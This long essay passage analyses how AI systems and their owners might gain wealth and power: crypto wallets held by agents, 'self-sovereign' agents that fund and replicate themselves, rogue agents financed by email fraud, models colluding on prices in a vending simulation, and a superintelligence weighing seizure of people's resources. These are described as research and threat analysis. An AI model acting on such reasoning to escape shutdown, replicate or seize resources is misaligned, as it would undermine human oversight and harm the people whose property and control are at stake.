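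Theft on this scale is smaller than the income of the largest trading firms. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put all cryptocurrency theft in 2025 at about $3.4 billion. In 2026, the Binance theft and the two April thefts alone came to almost $7 billion, less than half of what Citadel Securities took in from trading in nine months. More than nine tenths of that $7 billion was stolen in a single night, whereas a trading firm can expect to earn money again the next year.

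A system that starts with very little money could get rich much faster by theft than by trading. At the Medallion fund's average return of 66 per cent a year, turning $10,000 into $10 million would take nearly 14 years. A thief could take that much from one badly written contract in minutes, but would then have to spend it before anyone froze it.

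## Whether an AI system can hold and spend money

The third premise is that whoever holds the gains could keep and reinvest them until they grow large. Trading firms do this routinely. Whether an AI system could do it on its own account depends partly on what it means to hold money.

Suppose an AI agent directs the spending of a $10,000 fund. If the money is in a bank account belonging to Maria, who lets the agent use it, she legally owns the money and the agent can do only what she and the bank allow. If the money is cryptocurrency that only the agent's software can move, the agent has technical control, regardless of who legally owns the money. If Maria makes every payment herself but always follows the agent's advice, the agent has neither legal ownership nor technical control but still decides where the money goes.

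### What the law allows

Only people and bodies that the law treats as persons, such as companies, can own property. Software can't, and is itself property. A vending machine holds coins, but they belong to the machine's owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent actor and usually hold its developers or operators liable. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the developers of a chatbot.

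Before a bank or broker opens an account, somebody has to prove their identity, pass anti-money-laundering checks and accept liability. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) concludes that a software agent cannot simply appear as a counterparty in regulated markets, and that the legal principal is still a person or an institution. An AI system could in theory make every decision at a company, but the company, which belongs to its shareholders, would own the money.

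It is less clear who has to pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists the user, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer and the merchant as candidates, and says there may be no clear precedents yet. Qu and colleagues discuss giving AI systems a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them or make them carry insurance. The systems would then have to be allowed to hold assets. But full legal personhood could protect people who deliberately release a harmful system, so Qu and colleagues would make the system's funds open to seizure and keep the people who benefit from it liable too.

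### What a cryptocurrency key changes

A cryptocurrency key is a long secret number that authorises payments. The network accepts any payment signed with the right key and doesn't check whether a person signed it, so software with a key can spend money without a bank account. The key gives control of the money but not legal title to it. If an agent moved someone's bitcoin to its own address, a court would probably still consider that person the owner, but might be unable to get the bitcoin back.

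*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. A wallet, the software that stores keys, lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but whoever runs the agent's computers can still switch it off. The person who set up the wallet may also have a copy of the key. Most agent payments use stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Their issuers can freeze them, as two did after the theft from Binance in October 2026. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price swings make it hard to budget for next month's computing bill.

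Some developers have tried to put agents beyond anyone's control by running them on sealed hardware, which is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading the key or changing the program. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun, a live experiment in which such agents held wallets and paid for their own computing. Qu and colleagues consider most such agents fragile because they have a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies.

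Allen and colleagues call systems that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". They cite research in which models copied themselves on a machine they were already running on. In other tests they cite, models could do many of the steps of setting up a copy on outside computers, but not all of them, and had particular trouble with identity verification. American financial regulation has mainly applied to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue if no human directed an agent's transactions.

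The best-known AI system with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet. In 2024 it promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and people sent it tokens that were soon worth millions of dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, has been setting up a non-profit organisation to hold its assets, because Truth Terminal can't legally own them.

### Accounts and payments for agents

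The main commercial products keep a person in charge. In June 2026, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to a customer's existing account. According to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026), the customer can ask for a single recommendation, have the agent make one trade a day for a week, or give it an investment idea and let it run a strategy.

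The agent can use the customer's main balance or a separate portfolio. If it uses the separate portfolio, it can't see or touch anything else. Coinbase also monitors payments for suspicious activity. At launch, it said customers would "soon" be able to set exact rules on trade size and agent spending. Some other products give the software even less control. Yu and colleagues describe a service called TrueNorth that suggests trades but needs the user's approval to make them.

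Agents can also pay other programs directly. The most widely used system is x402, which Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched in May 2025. A payment works as follows:

1. An agent asks a website for something, such as a set of share prices.
2. The website replies with a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay in stablecoins.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the fee.

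Stripe and Tempo launched the rival Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026, and Visa helped extend it to bank cards. Under Google's AP2 scheme, users sign "mandates" that can limit what an agent buys, when, and at what price, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

The sums are small so far. Visa counts $15 million in x402 payments up to April 2026, after removing identified test payments and sham trades. The average payment was about 14 cents. The Machine Payments Protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

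Much of this may not be real commerce. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on one blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. More than half the value went from a wallet to itself or around a closed group of wallets. Because facilitators cover the fees, anyone can inflate the number of payments almost for free. Genuine trade between independent parties came to at most $20.3 million, and Ling and colleagues could trace only $188,000 of that to a named service. Of the 811 sellers in the main catalogue, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total. The blockchain doesn't record who controls a wallet, so even the genuine payments may not all come from AI agents.

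### When an agent can pay its own way

Qu and colleagues define a **self-sovereign agent** as a persistent AI system that can act online, and get and spend the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels of independence. At the first level, the agent depends on a sponsor for money and computers. At the second, it earns enough to cover its costs, but its host can still shut it down. At the third, it can start new copies of itself faster than others can remove them. At the fourth, it can also adapt its methods when conditions change.

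To reach the second level, an agent has to break even:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + computers and storage + payment fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. If the agent ran on that model all week, it would spend about $168, leaving about $32 to cover any other costs.

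An agent that breaks even can survive, but to grow it has to earn a surplus and spend it on something that also makes money. In this example, the agent would need a little over five weeks to save enough to run a second copy for one week. If every copy earned as much as the first and reinvested its surplus, the number of copies would double about every four weeks and pass 8,000 within a year.

But the copies would be competing for the same readers. Let R(n) be the total income of n copies and C the cost of running one. Another copy is worth starting only if

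R(n + 1) − R(n) ≥ C

Suppose advertisers will pay at most $20,000 a week for this kind of writing. A hundred copies would earn all of it and together have $3,200 a week left after costs. Another copy would cost $168 a week and bring in no more revenue. The copies could still save about $166,000 a year, but they would have to invest it in another business. Growth on the scale that Karnofsky imagines therefore needs a market large enough for millions of copies, or many markets.

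Crime could provide a larger income. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, initially thought that agents outside human control might struggle to earn enough to expand, but changed its mind. It calculated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier. If each copy cost $1 an hour to run, $200 million would keep about 23,000 running all year. However, the 5 per cent is an assumption, and the estimate does not subtract costs. Larger frauds also attract more attention from banks and the police.

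METR's later work was more reassuring about shutdown. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models at four AI companies. According to a summary of the report, agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very robust against people trying to shut them down. More capable models have come out since.

Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term, but say that none fully exists and list several obstacles. One is that agents often fail at whole jobs. In the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time, though this 2025 result predates current models. Small errors accumulate over long tasks, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions can get worse at things it used to do well. Few tests measure income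 and costs together, so an agent that completes a job may still have lost money on it.

### Agents running small businesses

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, comes closer to measuring profit. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, setting prices and ordering stock. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent also has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money left at the end.

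*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the rankings earlier in 2026 with an average of $7,204. According to the same page, a run produces 60 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models generate), and the agents' instructions list the cost as $100 per million. At that rate, a run costs $6,000 to $10,000.

In August, three newer models ran competing machines in a different version of the test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. The test had already deducted the computing bill, and this amount would cover it a second time if the model used a similar amount of text. The models also discussed keeping prices up, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested.

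Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy in the standard version would make about $63,000 a year, so there was still plenty of room for improvement. The simulation also gives the agent a ready-made business, so the agent doesn't have to register a company, sign a lease or persuade a bank to open an account.

Real shops have been harder for AI systems to run. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude lost money at first, partly because it sold things below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped making losses. Futurism describes a less successful trial at a newspaper's office, where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ran out of money after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine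 and a live fish. In both trials, people provided the premises and the starting money, and covered the losses.

### Agents in a world of scarcity

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents a reason to earn. They created 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of "energy", needed 3 units a day to stay active and used 0.08 each time it ran its model. An agent that ran out was eliminated. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, but had no instructions about whether to cooperate.

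In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers. Thirty-two of these rescued an agent that couldn't have paid its next daily charge. Some agents made loans or offered access to work in return for votes. In half of the worlds, an elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the leader had no power and the computer assigned them at random. When the leader had power, inequality was higher, but there were fewer days when no one got work.

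The agents did not earn enough energy to support themselves. Based on Zhang and Shang's totals for the 12 worlds, they used about 3,840 units and earned 944, roughly a quarter of what they used. The rest came from their starting supply. The available puzzles were worth 70 units a day, more than twice the 29 or so that six agents used, but the agents solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds.

The experiment is good evidence that the rules of a simulated world affect how agents treat one another, because Zhang and Shang changed one rule at a time. When running out of energy no longer had consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds, but competition for the puzzles continued. The experiment can't show that agents care about their own survival, because models learn about loans, elections and helping people in need from human writing and could be imitating it. It also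 doesn't show whether agents could support themselves in a real economy, since energy wasn't money, nobody outside the simulation bought anything, and agents couldn't use a surplus to run more copies of themselves. Each comparison also involved only a few worlds.

### Who is most likely to hold the money

The most plausible holder of large sums today is the firm that owns the AI system. The firm already has bank accounts, exchange memberships and capital, and the law treats the system's earnings as the firm's. The most plausible holder of small sums is the person who directs the agent, such as a Coinbase customer or Joel Rieger with his options program. An AI system can control a wallet and pay small bills. There is little evidence that any has supported itself for long through its own work, let alone grown rich, though one that did so quietly might be hard to notice.

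Influencing its owner is a more realistic way for an AI system to direct a lot of money soon. If the owner approves whatever the system recommends, the system gets most of the benefits of wealth without needing legal rights or its own private key. It doesn't have to earn enough to cover its costs, as long as the owner keeps paying them.

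## From trading gains to concentrated economic power

The fourth premise is that enough money buys control over real resources and people. A billion dollars can buy a data centre but not a country, so it matters how large a share of the world's wealth a single AI system, firm or person could acquire.

### How fast a share can grow

Suppose everyone else's wealth grows at a continuously compounded rate r, one holder's grows at r + δ, and nobody spends anything. If the holder starts with A and everyone else with B, the ratio between them after t years is

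A·e^((r + δ)t) / B·e^(rt) = (A/B) · e^(δt)

The ordinary return r cancels out, so only the advantage δ matters. A holder starting with 0.1 per cent of all wealth has 1/999 as much as everyone else combined, and owns half of all wealth when e^(δt) reaches 999. That takes about 69 years if δ is 10 per cent, and about 14 years if it is 50 per cent.

The world's wealth is very roughly $500 trillion. By this formula, a fund with Medallion's $10 billion and 66 per cent average return would own half the world's wealth in about 25 years if everyone else earned 8 per cent. Medallion has traded since 1988 and owns far less than that.

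The formula goes wrong by assuming that δ stays the same as the holder grows. A trader's excess profit depends on the size of the market, so it makes up a smaller and smaller percentage of a growing fortune. Take a holder with $500 billion that can also predict a 1 per cent gain in every American share every day, which an earlier section valued at about $102 billion a year. Its excess return starts at 20 per cent. If everyone else's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, its share changes as follows:

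| Advantage over everyone else | Share after 50 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year at any size | 13% | 96% |
| $102 billion a year, growing by 5% a year with the market | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| $102 billion a year, never growing | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Trading alone is therefore very unlikely to give anyone most of the world's wealth, but far less than 2.1 per cent of it could be enough to do a great deal of harm. That share of today's total would be more than $10 trillion, about twice the value of Apple, which Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts at $5.1 trillion.

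The advantage of spending less than other people doesn't shrink as the holder's wealth grows. If everyone else spends 3 per cent of their wealth each year and the holder spends nothing, δ is 3 per cent even when they all own the same investments. A 0.1 per cent share of total wealth would then grow to half in about 230 years. At present, people also save from their wages, which offsets much of this advantage.

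### What could keep one firm ahead

A trader's lead might last longer if success made the trader better. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, study this possibility for firms in general. Each firm in their model tries to predict the best way to make its product, and the best way drifts over time. Every sale produces data that improves the firm's predictions, which leads to better products, more sales and more data.

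They measure a firm's knowledge, Ω, as one divided by the variance of its prediction error. From one period to the next,

new Ω = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ²) + new data

Here σ² measures how much the best method drifts, and ρ measures how strongly the past carries over. Let ρ be 1 and σ² be 0.1. A firm with an Ω of 1 keeps 1/1.1, or 0.91, so it loses 9 per cent of its knowledge each period. A firm with an Ω of 100 keeps 1/0.11, or 9.1, so it loses 91 per cent. The leader therefore has to replace almost everything it knows each period to stay where it is. It also benefits less from learning more, because its predictions are already nearly as good as they can be.

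Data therefore helps a growing firm most when the firm has little of it. Small firms can get stuck because they sell too little to learn much. Those that escape grow quickly until diminishing returns set in, so few firms stay medium-sized. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that data about stock orders loses value faster than data about, say, customers' tastes, so a lead in trading data should be especially hard to keep. In their model, however, data used for research can sustain growth, and AI developers use data this way.

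Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018), in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, argue that large firms give investors more data to analyse, which makes their shares less risky to hold. These firms can therefore raise money more cheaply and grow larger still. By contrast, Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, find that small firms that are good with data can overtake established ones, provided somebody finances their early losses.

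Frontier AI models, the most capable ones, also give large funds an advantage because they cost the same to develop however much money their owner invests with them. If staying at the frontier costs $10 billion a year, a fund with $1 trillion needs an extra return of 1 per cent to pay for it, while a fund with $10 billion needs 100 per cent. Actual costs are higher than in this example. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months.

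High-frequency trading couldn't pay such a bill, since traders' races to be first in the world's stock markets are worth perhaps $10 billion a year in total. AI developers instead cover their costs by selling access to their models, which gives thousands of competing traders the same abilities. A developer could keep its best model for its own trading, but it would have to expect to earn more from trading than from customers, and to stay ahead of other developers that might release an equally good model.

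Outside investors can also share in the gains, but often late. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a "privatization of returns", in which much of young firms' growth happens before the public can buy shares. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000, a figure that later rose to 19 per cent.

Anthropic, for example, almost quadrupled in value in the nine months before ordinary investors could buy its shares directly, partly because of new investment. It was worth $380 billion in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*) and $965 billion in a later private funding round (Gerut, 2026). The price of its public share sale in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. The 980 million shares on offer made up about 5 per cent of the company. Small investors could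 get up to a fifth of them, or about 1 per cent of the company (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

### How AI has made people rich so far

The largest AI fortunes have come from selling products and services and from owning shares in the companies that sell them. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, was worth $3.6 trillion in November 2026. Anthropic, which sells the use of its models, said in May that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Both companies passed $1 trillion in value far sooner than anyone could earn that much by winning every high-frequency race, which would take a century or more.

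A company's market value is different from the money it can spend. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, valuing it at $1.75 trillion. About $260 billion of market value disappeared within hours, although the company still had all its computers. Anthropic itself received about $79 billion from the sale, before fees, which would cover its computing commitments for little more than a year. Ortutay adds that the company was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules.

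This is the closest real case to the fourth premise, because the money buys data centres on an enormous scale. But unlike a trader's profits, it depends on customers, investors and lenders continuing to provide it.

American workers are getting a smaller share of what businesses earn. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that their share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, while corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in that quarter. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2 per cent, in 1960.

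AI can't explain most of this decline. The share was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so most of the fall came long before companies used today's AI systems. Unemployment also remained fairly low in 2026, which suggests that machines haven't replaced workers in general, but the figures do show that a growing part of American income already goes to owners of capital.

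### If machines do the work

However rich a family is today, it can't own the next generation of workers. People are the world's most productive resource, and each generation earns wages and builds its own savings, which dilutes old fortunes. If machines did all the work, their owners would also own whatever the machines made, including more machines. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources could keep that share for a very long time just by reinvesting. This argument assumes that machines can replace nearly all paid work and that owners keep control of what the machines produce.

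Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay that takes the argument further. In the essay's scenario, AI systems also start and run the businesses, so nobody can get rich by founding one. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so δ is zero and each person's share of total wealth stays fixed.

Money would also buy talent more easily than it does now. Rich investors often struggle to recognise talented people, many of whom don't want to work for them. A talented AI system could work for anyone who paid for the computers. Governments would also have less reason to look after citizens whose work no longer made the country strong.

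Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt and thinks government intervention is pretty likely. Voters may oppose wealth taxes while they think growth depends on investors, but they may feel differently about taxing "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A tax that kept the owners' return below the economy's growth rate would gradually shrink their share.

He also points out that early savers could become rich from small amounts. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved $25,000 of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, so the widest gaps might be between generations. The tax is the stronger reply, but it requires a government that is still accountable to voters, and the essay gives reasons to doubt that governments would be.

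Trammell and Patel expect something worse than frozen shares. Their argument has four steps:

1. In the past, accumulating capital tended to correct inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra capital earned less and made workers more valuable.
2. Once machines can do everything workers do, extra capital stays useful, and nearly all income goes to its owners.
3. Ownership is far more concentrated than income. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent.
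4. The rich save more and have access to better investments, so their share keeps growing.

They conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They don't think investing skill would matter for long. An automated version of a firm like Jane Street might do better at first because of its private knowledge, but that knowledge would go out of date. In the long run, the biggest winners would be people who started rich, saved almost everything and took the right amount of risk.

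Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the essay makes two separate claims, one about workers' income and one about the tax. Either could be wrong without the other. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises an objection from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays the same. He also notes that people found other valuable work when their labour was no longer needed in farming. This history is weaker evidence about machines that could also do the new work.

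The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that even if people owned all the capital at the start, they could lose control of the economy without violence or lawbreaking. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and ran the governments. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, and in many countries this happened peacefully. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and the landowners understood the prospects of these businesses less well than the founders did.

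AI could likewise create forms of capital that existing investors don't recognise in time. An index fund wouldn't solve this, because it leaves out the young firms where much of the growth happens. Shareholders already know less than managers about the companies they own, and AI managers would widen that gap.

Beren also argues that small losses compound. If AI systems gained 1 per cent of people's wealth in each round of investment, people's share after n rounds would be 0.99^n, which falls to half after 69 rounds. If they gained 50 per cent each time, people would have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

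This calculation assumes that none of the AI systems' wealth returns to people. If people regained 3 per cent of it each round, through taxes for example, their share would settle at three quarters. Beren's argument also depends on AI systems accumulating property and pursuing their own aims. The law doesn't let software own anything, and Beren accepts that there is little direct economic incentive to build such independent agents. But the point about managers doesn't depend on AI systems having property or aims of their own. People could keep legal title to everything while AI systems made the decisions, and might live better than they do now.

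### Trade, tax or take

An AI system strong enough to ignore the law wouldn't need money to get resources. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks whether such a system would take everything. In Thompson's model, the system cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the system can buy it or steal it.

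If people can still punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the system expects punishment and buys the zinc. Now suppose it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The system gets S this year and only s in each later year. If it takes a smaller amount, T, people stay and it gets T every year. Let d be the value it places today on one unit next year. Taking less is better when

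T / (1 − d) ≥ S + d·s / (1 − d), or d ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, d has to be at least two thirds.

The same condition applies when people have nowhere to go, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson compares the system to a ruler who taxes subjects instead of plundering them. In the worst case, the system can take things only once. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and offer to make more if the system pays in advance. It will pay if it is patient enough to wait for the zinc.

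Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient. Thompson expects software to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

But a long-lived system isn't necessarily patient. If it can reinvest what it takes and grow it by 50 per cent a year, a unit next year is worth only 1/1.5, or two thirds, of a unit today, which is exactly the threshold in the example. If it can double its resources every year, d falls to a half, and it does better by taking everything at once. The rapid growth that makes an AI system worrying in the wealth-share arithmetic therefore also gives it a reason to be impatient. Rivals might not protect people either, because if they collude, as Thompson recognises, people would have no alternative.

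The model also assumes that people produce something the system couldn't easily replace. If it could run the mines with its own machines and get 45 a year after seizing them, s would be larger than T, and no amount of patience would protect the owners. Thompson argues that the system's computing power might have better uses than mining, so it would gain by leaving that work to people. This economic principle, called comparative advantage, implies that human work would still be worth something, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would be worth as much as the food, land and energy people need.

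Even when the condition holds, people survive but have no say in how much the system takes. Thompson acknowledges that the same logic would apply to a slave-owner. The model therefore gives some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would destroy everyone, but much less reason to think people would stay in control.

### Money and the power to keep it

A rich trader begins with purchasing power, not that kind of strength. Purchasing power works only if someone is willing to sell and the state protects what the trader buys. Political power includes the ability to change the rules that protect property, and a government can tax or seize a fortune.

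Governments are strongly tempted to tax away a fortune once it exists. In *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, Hemel (2024) explains that once people have made all their saving decisions, economists generally agree that the best tax on capital is 100 per cent, because a tax today can't change past decisions. Under a well-known theorem, the best rate is zero before anyone has saved or become richer than anyone else. Real governments are always somewhere in between, and seizing one fortune may discourage the next person from saving. Taxing the profits of high-frequency trading races is easier to justify, because discouraging the races would do society little harm.

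Owners of capital can respond to a tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor earns 5 per cent a year and puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade. If the return is 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. A tax would then work only if countries coordinated, and the country that attracted the most capital might become too powerful for the others to threaten.

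Owners must also be able to prove what they own. A share in a company is an entry in a record, and convincing forgeries could leave courts unsure whose record to believe. Reliable institutions could probably cope, since societies ran property systems long before they had photographs or recordings. But small owners would find it harder than large ones to defend a disputed claim.

Money can buy some political power directly, through lobbying, campaign spending and jobs for former officials. A wealthy company can also gain power by making a government depend on it. A state that relied on one company's AI systems to collect taxes or defend its borders would find it hard to confiscate those systems.

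Trammell and Patel warn that a ruling elite with an obedient robot army could suppress a revolt without popular support. They hope ordinary people would keep some influence through their ability to cause destruction. A commenter objects that this ability could make a large, free population look like a danger to be contained. At present, seizing a trader's assets takes police officers, bank staff and judges, whom the trader would have to bribe, persuade or replace to stop the seizure.

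## Rules and market designs that limit these gains

A government may find it easier to change the rules that let traders get rich than to seize their fortunes afterwards. The best-studied case is high-frequency trading, where firms race to trade at out-of-date prices because exchanges process messages one at a time.

### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions instead. An exchange that held one every tenth of a second would work like this:

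1. During each interval, the exchange collects orders without showing them to anyone. Traders can still change or cancel theirs.
2. At the end of the interval, it adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price, and finds the price at which the two match.
3. Everyone who offered to pay more than that price, or to accept less, trades at that price. If too many orders are exactly at the price, those from earlier intervals go first and the exchange chooses among the rest at random.
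4. The exchange publishes the price and the remaining orders, and the next interval begins.

Suppose the market maker is offering 100 shares at $10.02 when news from Chicago makes them worth $10.10, and her four rivals are each 10 microseconds faster than she is. Their lead matters only if the news arrives in the 10 microseconds when they can still buy but she can no longer cancel. The full interval lasts 100,000 microseconds, so this happens with one piece of news in 10,000. With 15 pieces of news an hour, that is about once in 667 hours of trading.

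Even then, the rivals have to outbid one another. A bid of $10.05 loses to a bid of $10.07, so competition pushes the price to about $10.10, and the market maker sells at that price instead of $10.02. The rivals make almost no profit, so they have little reason to pay for faster equipment.

The London study estimates that ending the races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17 per cent. This figure was calculated from race profits, not measured after an exchange changed its rules.

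Auctions would make an investor wait a twentieth of a second on average, which hardly matters. But a trader who buys shares on one exchange and sells futures on another couldn't be sure that both orders would go through, and might trade less as a result. Auctions also do little to limit gains from private forecasts. A system that knew several seconds ahead of everyone else that a share would rise could still bid for it.

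Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years, eventually one every five seconds, before it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. This shows that a large stock market can run on auctions. Taiwan's experience is a poor test of what ending the races would save, because five seconds is much longer than the intervals reformers propose. The switch also happened on the day American shares hit their pandemic low, so its effect on spreads is hard to separate from the effect of the panic.

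### Speed bumps, and why exchanges keep the race

A **speed bump** is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. If it delays every message equally, it doesn't help a market maker with an ordinary quote, because her cancellation arrives late too. The American exchange IEX, which delays messages by 350 microseconds, avoids this problem by repricing certain orders itself, without the delay. Other exchanges delay only the orders that would trade against an existing quote.

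TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a delay of this second type in 2015, lasting one to three thousandths of a second. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, concluded that market makers used it to withdraw quotes when they saw part of a large order trade elsewhere, which made trading more expensive for other investors. But a Bank of Canada study by Anderson and colleagues (2018) found no effect on trading costs across the whole market. The delay may therefore have protected market makers from their customers as well as from snipers. A batch auction on one exchange could have the same drawback if other exchanges kept trading continuously.

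Exchanges have a financial reason not to switch to auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim, in *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, estimate that American stock exchanges earned about $1 billion in 2018 from selling fast data and connections. An exchange that switched would lose this income, but it could attract investors by lowering their overall trading costs, even while charging a slightly higher fee per trade. If its competitors then copied it, they would all lose their income from speed, and competition would push their trading fees back down. An exchange that expects this has no reason to go first. A regulator would probably have to require the change, or stop others from copying the first exchange for a few years.

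Trading firms may also resist such designs. When American regulators approved an order type on the stock exchange IEX that automatically moves away from a price about to become outdated, Citadel Securities sued to block it, but lost in 2022.

### Taxes on trades and on occupations

Profits from the London races were about 2 basis points of the value traded in them, so a tax of 2 basis points on each trade would eliminate the average race profit. But all investors would pay the tax, and the races cost them only about 0.53 basis points. Society could still gain, because the government can spend the tax revenue, whereas the race uses up engineers' work. However, market makers also earn small margins and would widen their spreads to cover the tax.

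The effect of a tax on trading depends partly on how easily traders can avoid it. Sweden taxed share trades made through Swedish brokers from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. Umlauf (1993) found that 60 per cent of trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares then moved to London. Britain's 0.5 per cent stamp duty is harder to avoid because it applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer is, though many professional traders are exempt.

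France began taxing purchases of shares in its large companies in 2012. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that the tax reduced trading, which made the market less liquid. They found no sign that it improved the market by driving out harmful traders. But the tax applied only to a buyer's net purchases each day, so a firm that bought and sold the same number of shares within a day paid nothing. The French results are therefore little evidence of what a tax on the races themselves would do.

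A government could instead tax occupations that take more than they create. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2017) uses estimates of how much each profession helps or harms everyone else. Even an ordinary income tax can move people into more useful jobs. Suppose a physicist could earn $500,000 as a trader or $100,000 as a teacher, and would give up to $250,000 a year in take-home pay to teach. Without a tax, trading pays $400,000 more, so she becomes a trader. A 50 per cent tax cuts the difference to $200,000, which is less than she is willing to give up, so she becomes a teacher.

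Lockwood and colleagues find that using income tax this way does little good, and that separate taxes and subsidies for each profession would do far more. They also stress that the estimates of harm and benefit are very uncertain.

An income tax wouldn't have even this small effect on an AI system, which doesn't give up pay to do work it enjoys. If trading earns its owner $500,000 and tutoring earns $100,000, a 50 per cent tax leaves $250,000 and $50,000, so trading still earns more. Only a higher tax on trading than on other work could change that. The government would then have to distinguish useful trading from the rest, and the owner would have an incentive to describe the system's trading as other work.

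### Laws that look for intent

American and European competition law mainly targets agreements between rivals. In the Nasdaq case, investigators had recordings of the dealers' conversations. Two programs that have each learned to place smaller orders haven't agreed to anything, and there are no messages between them for investigators to find.

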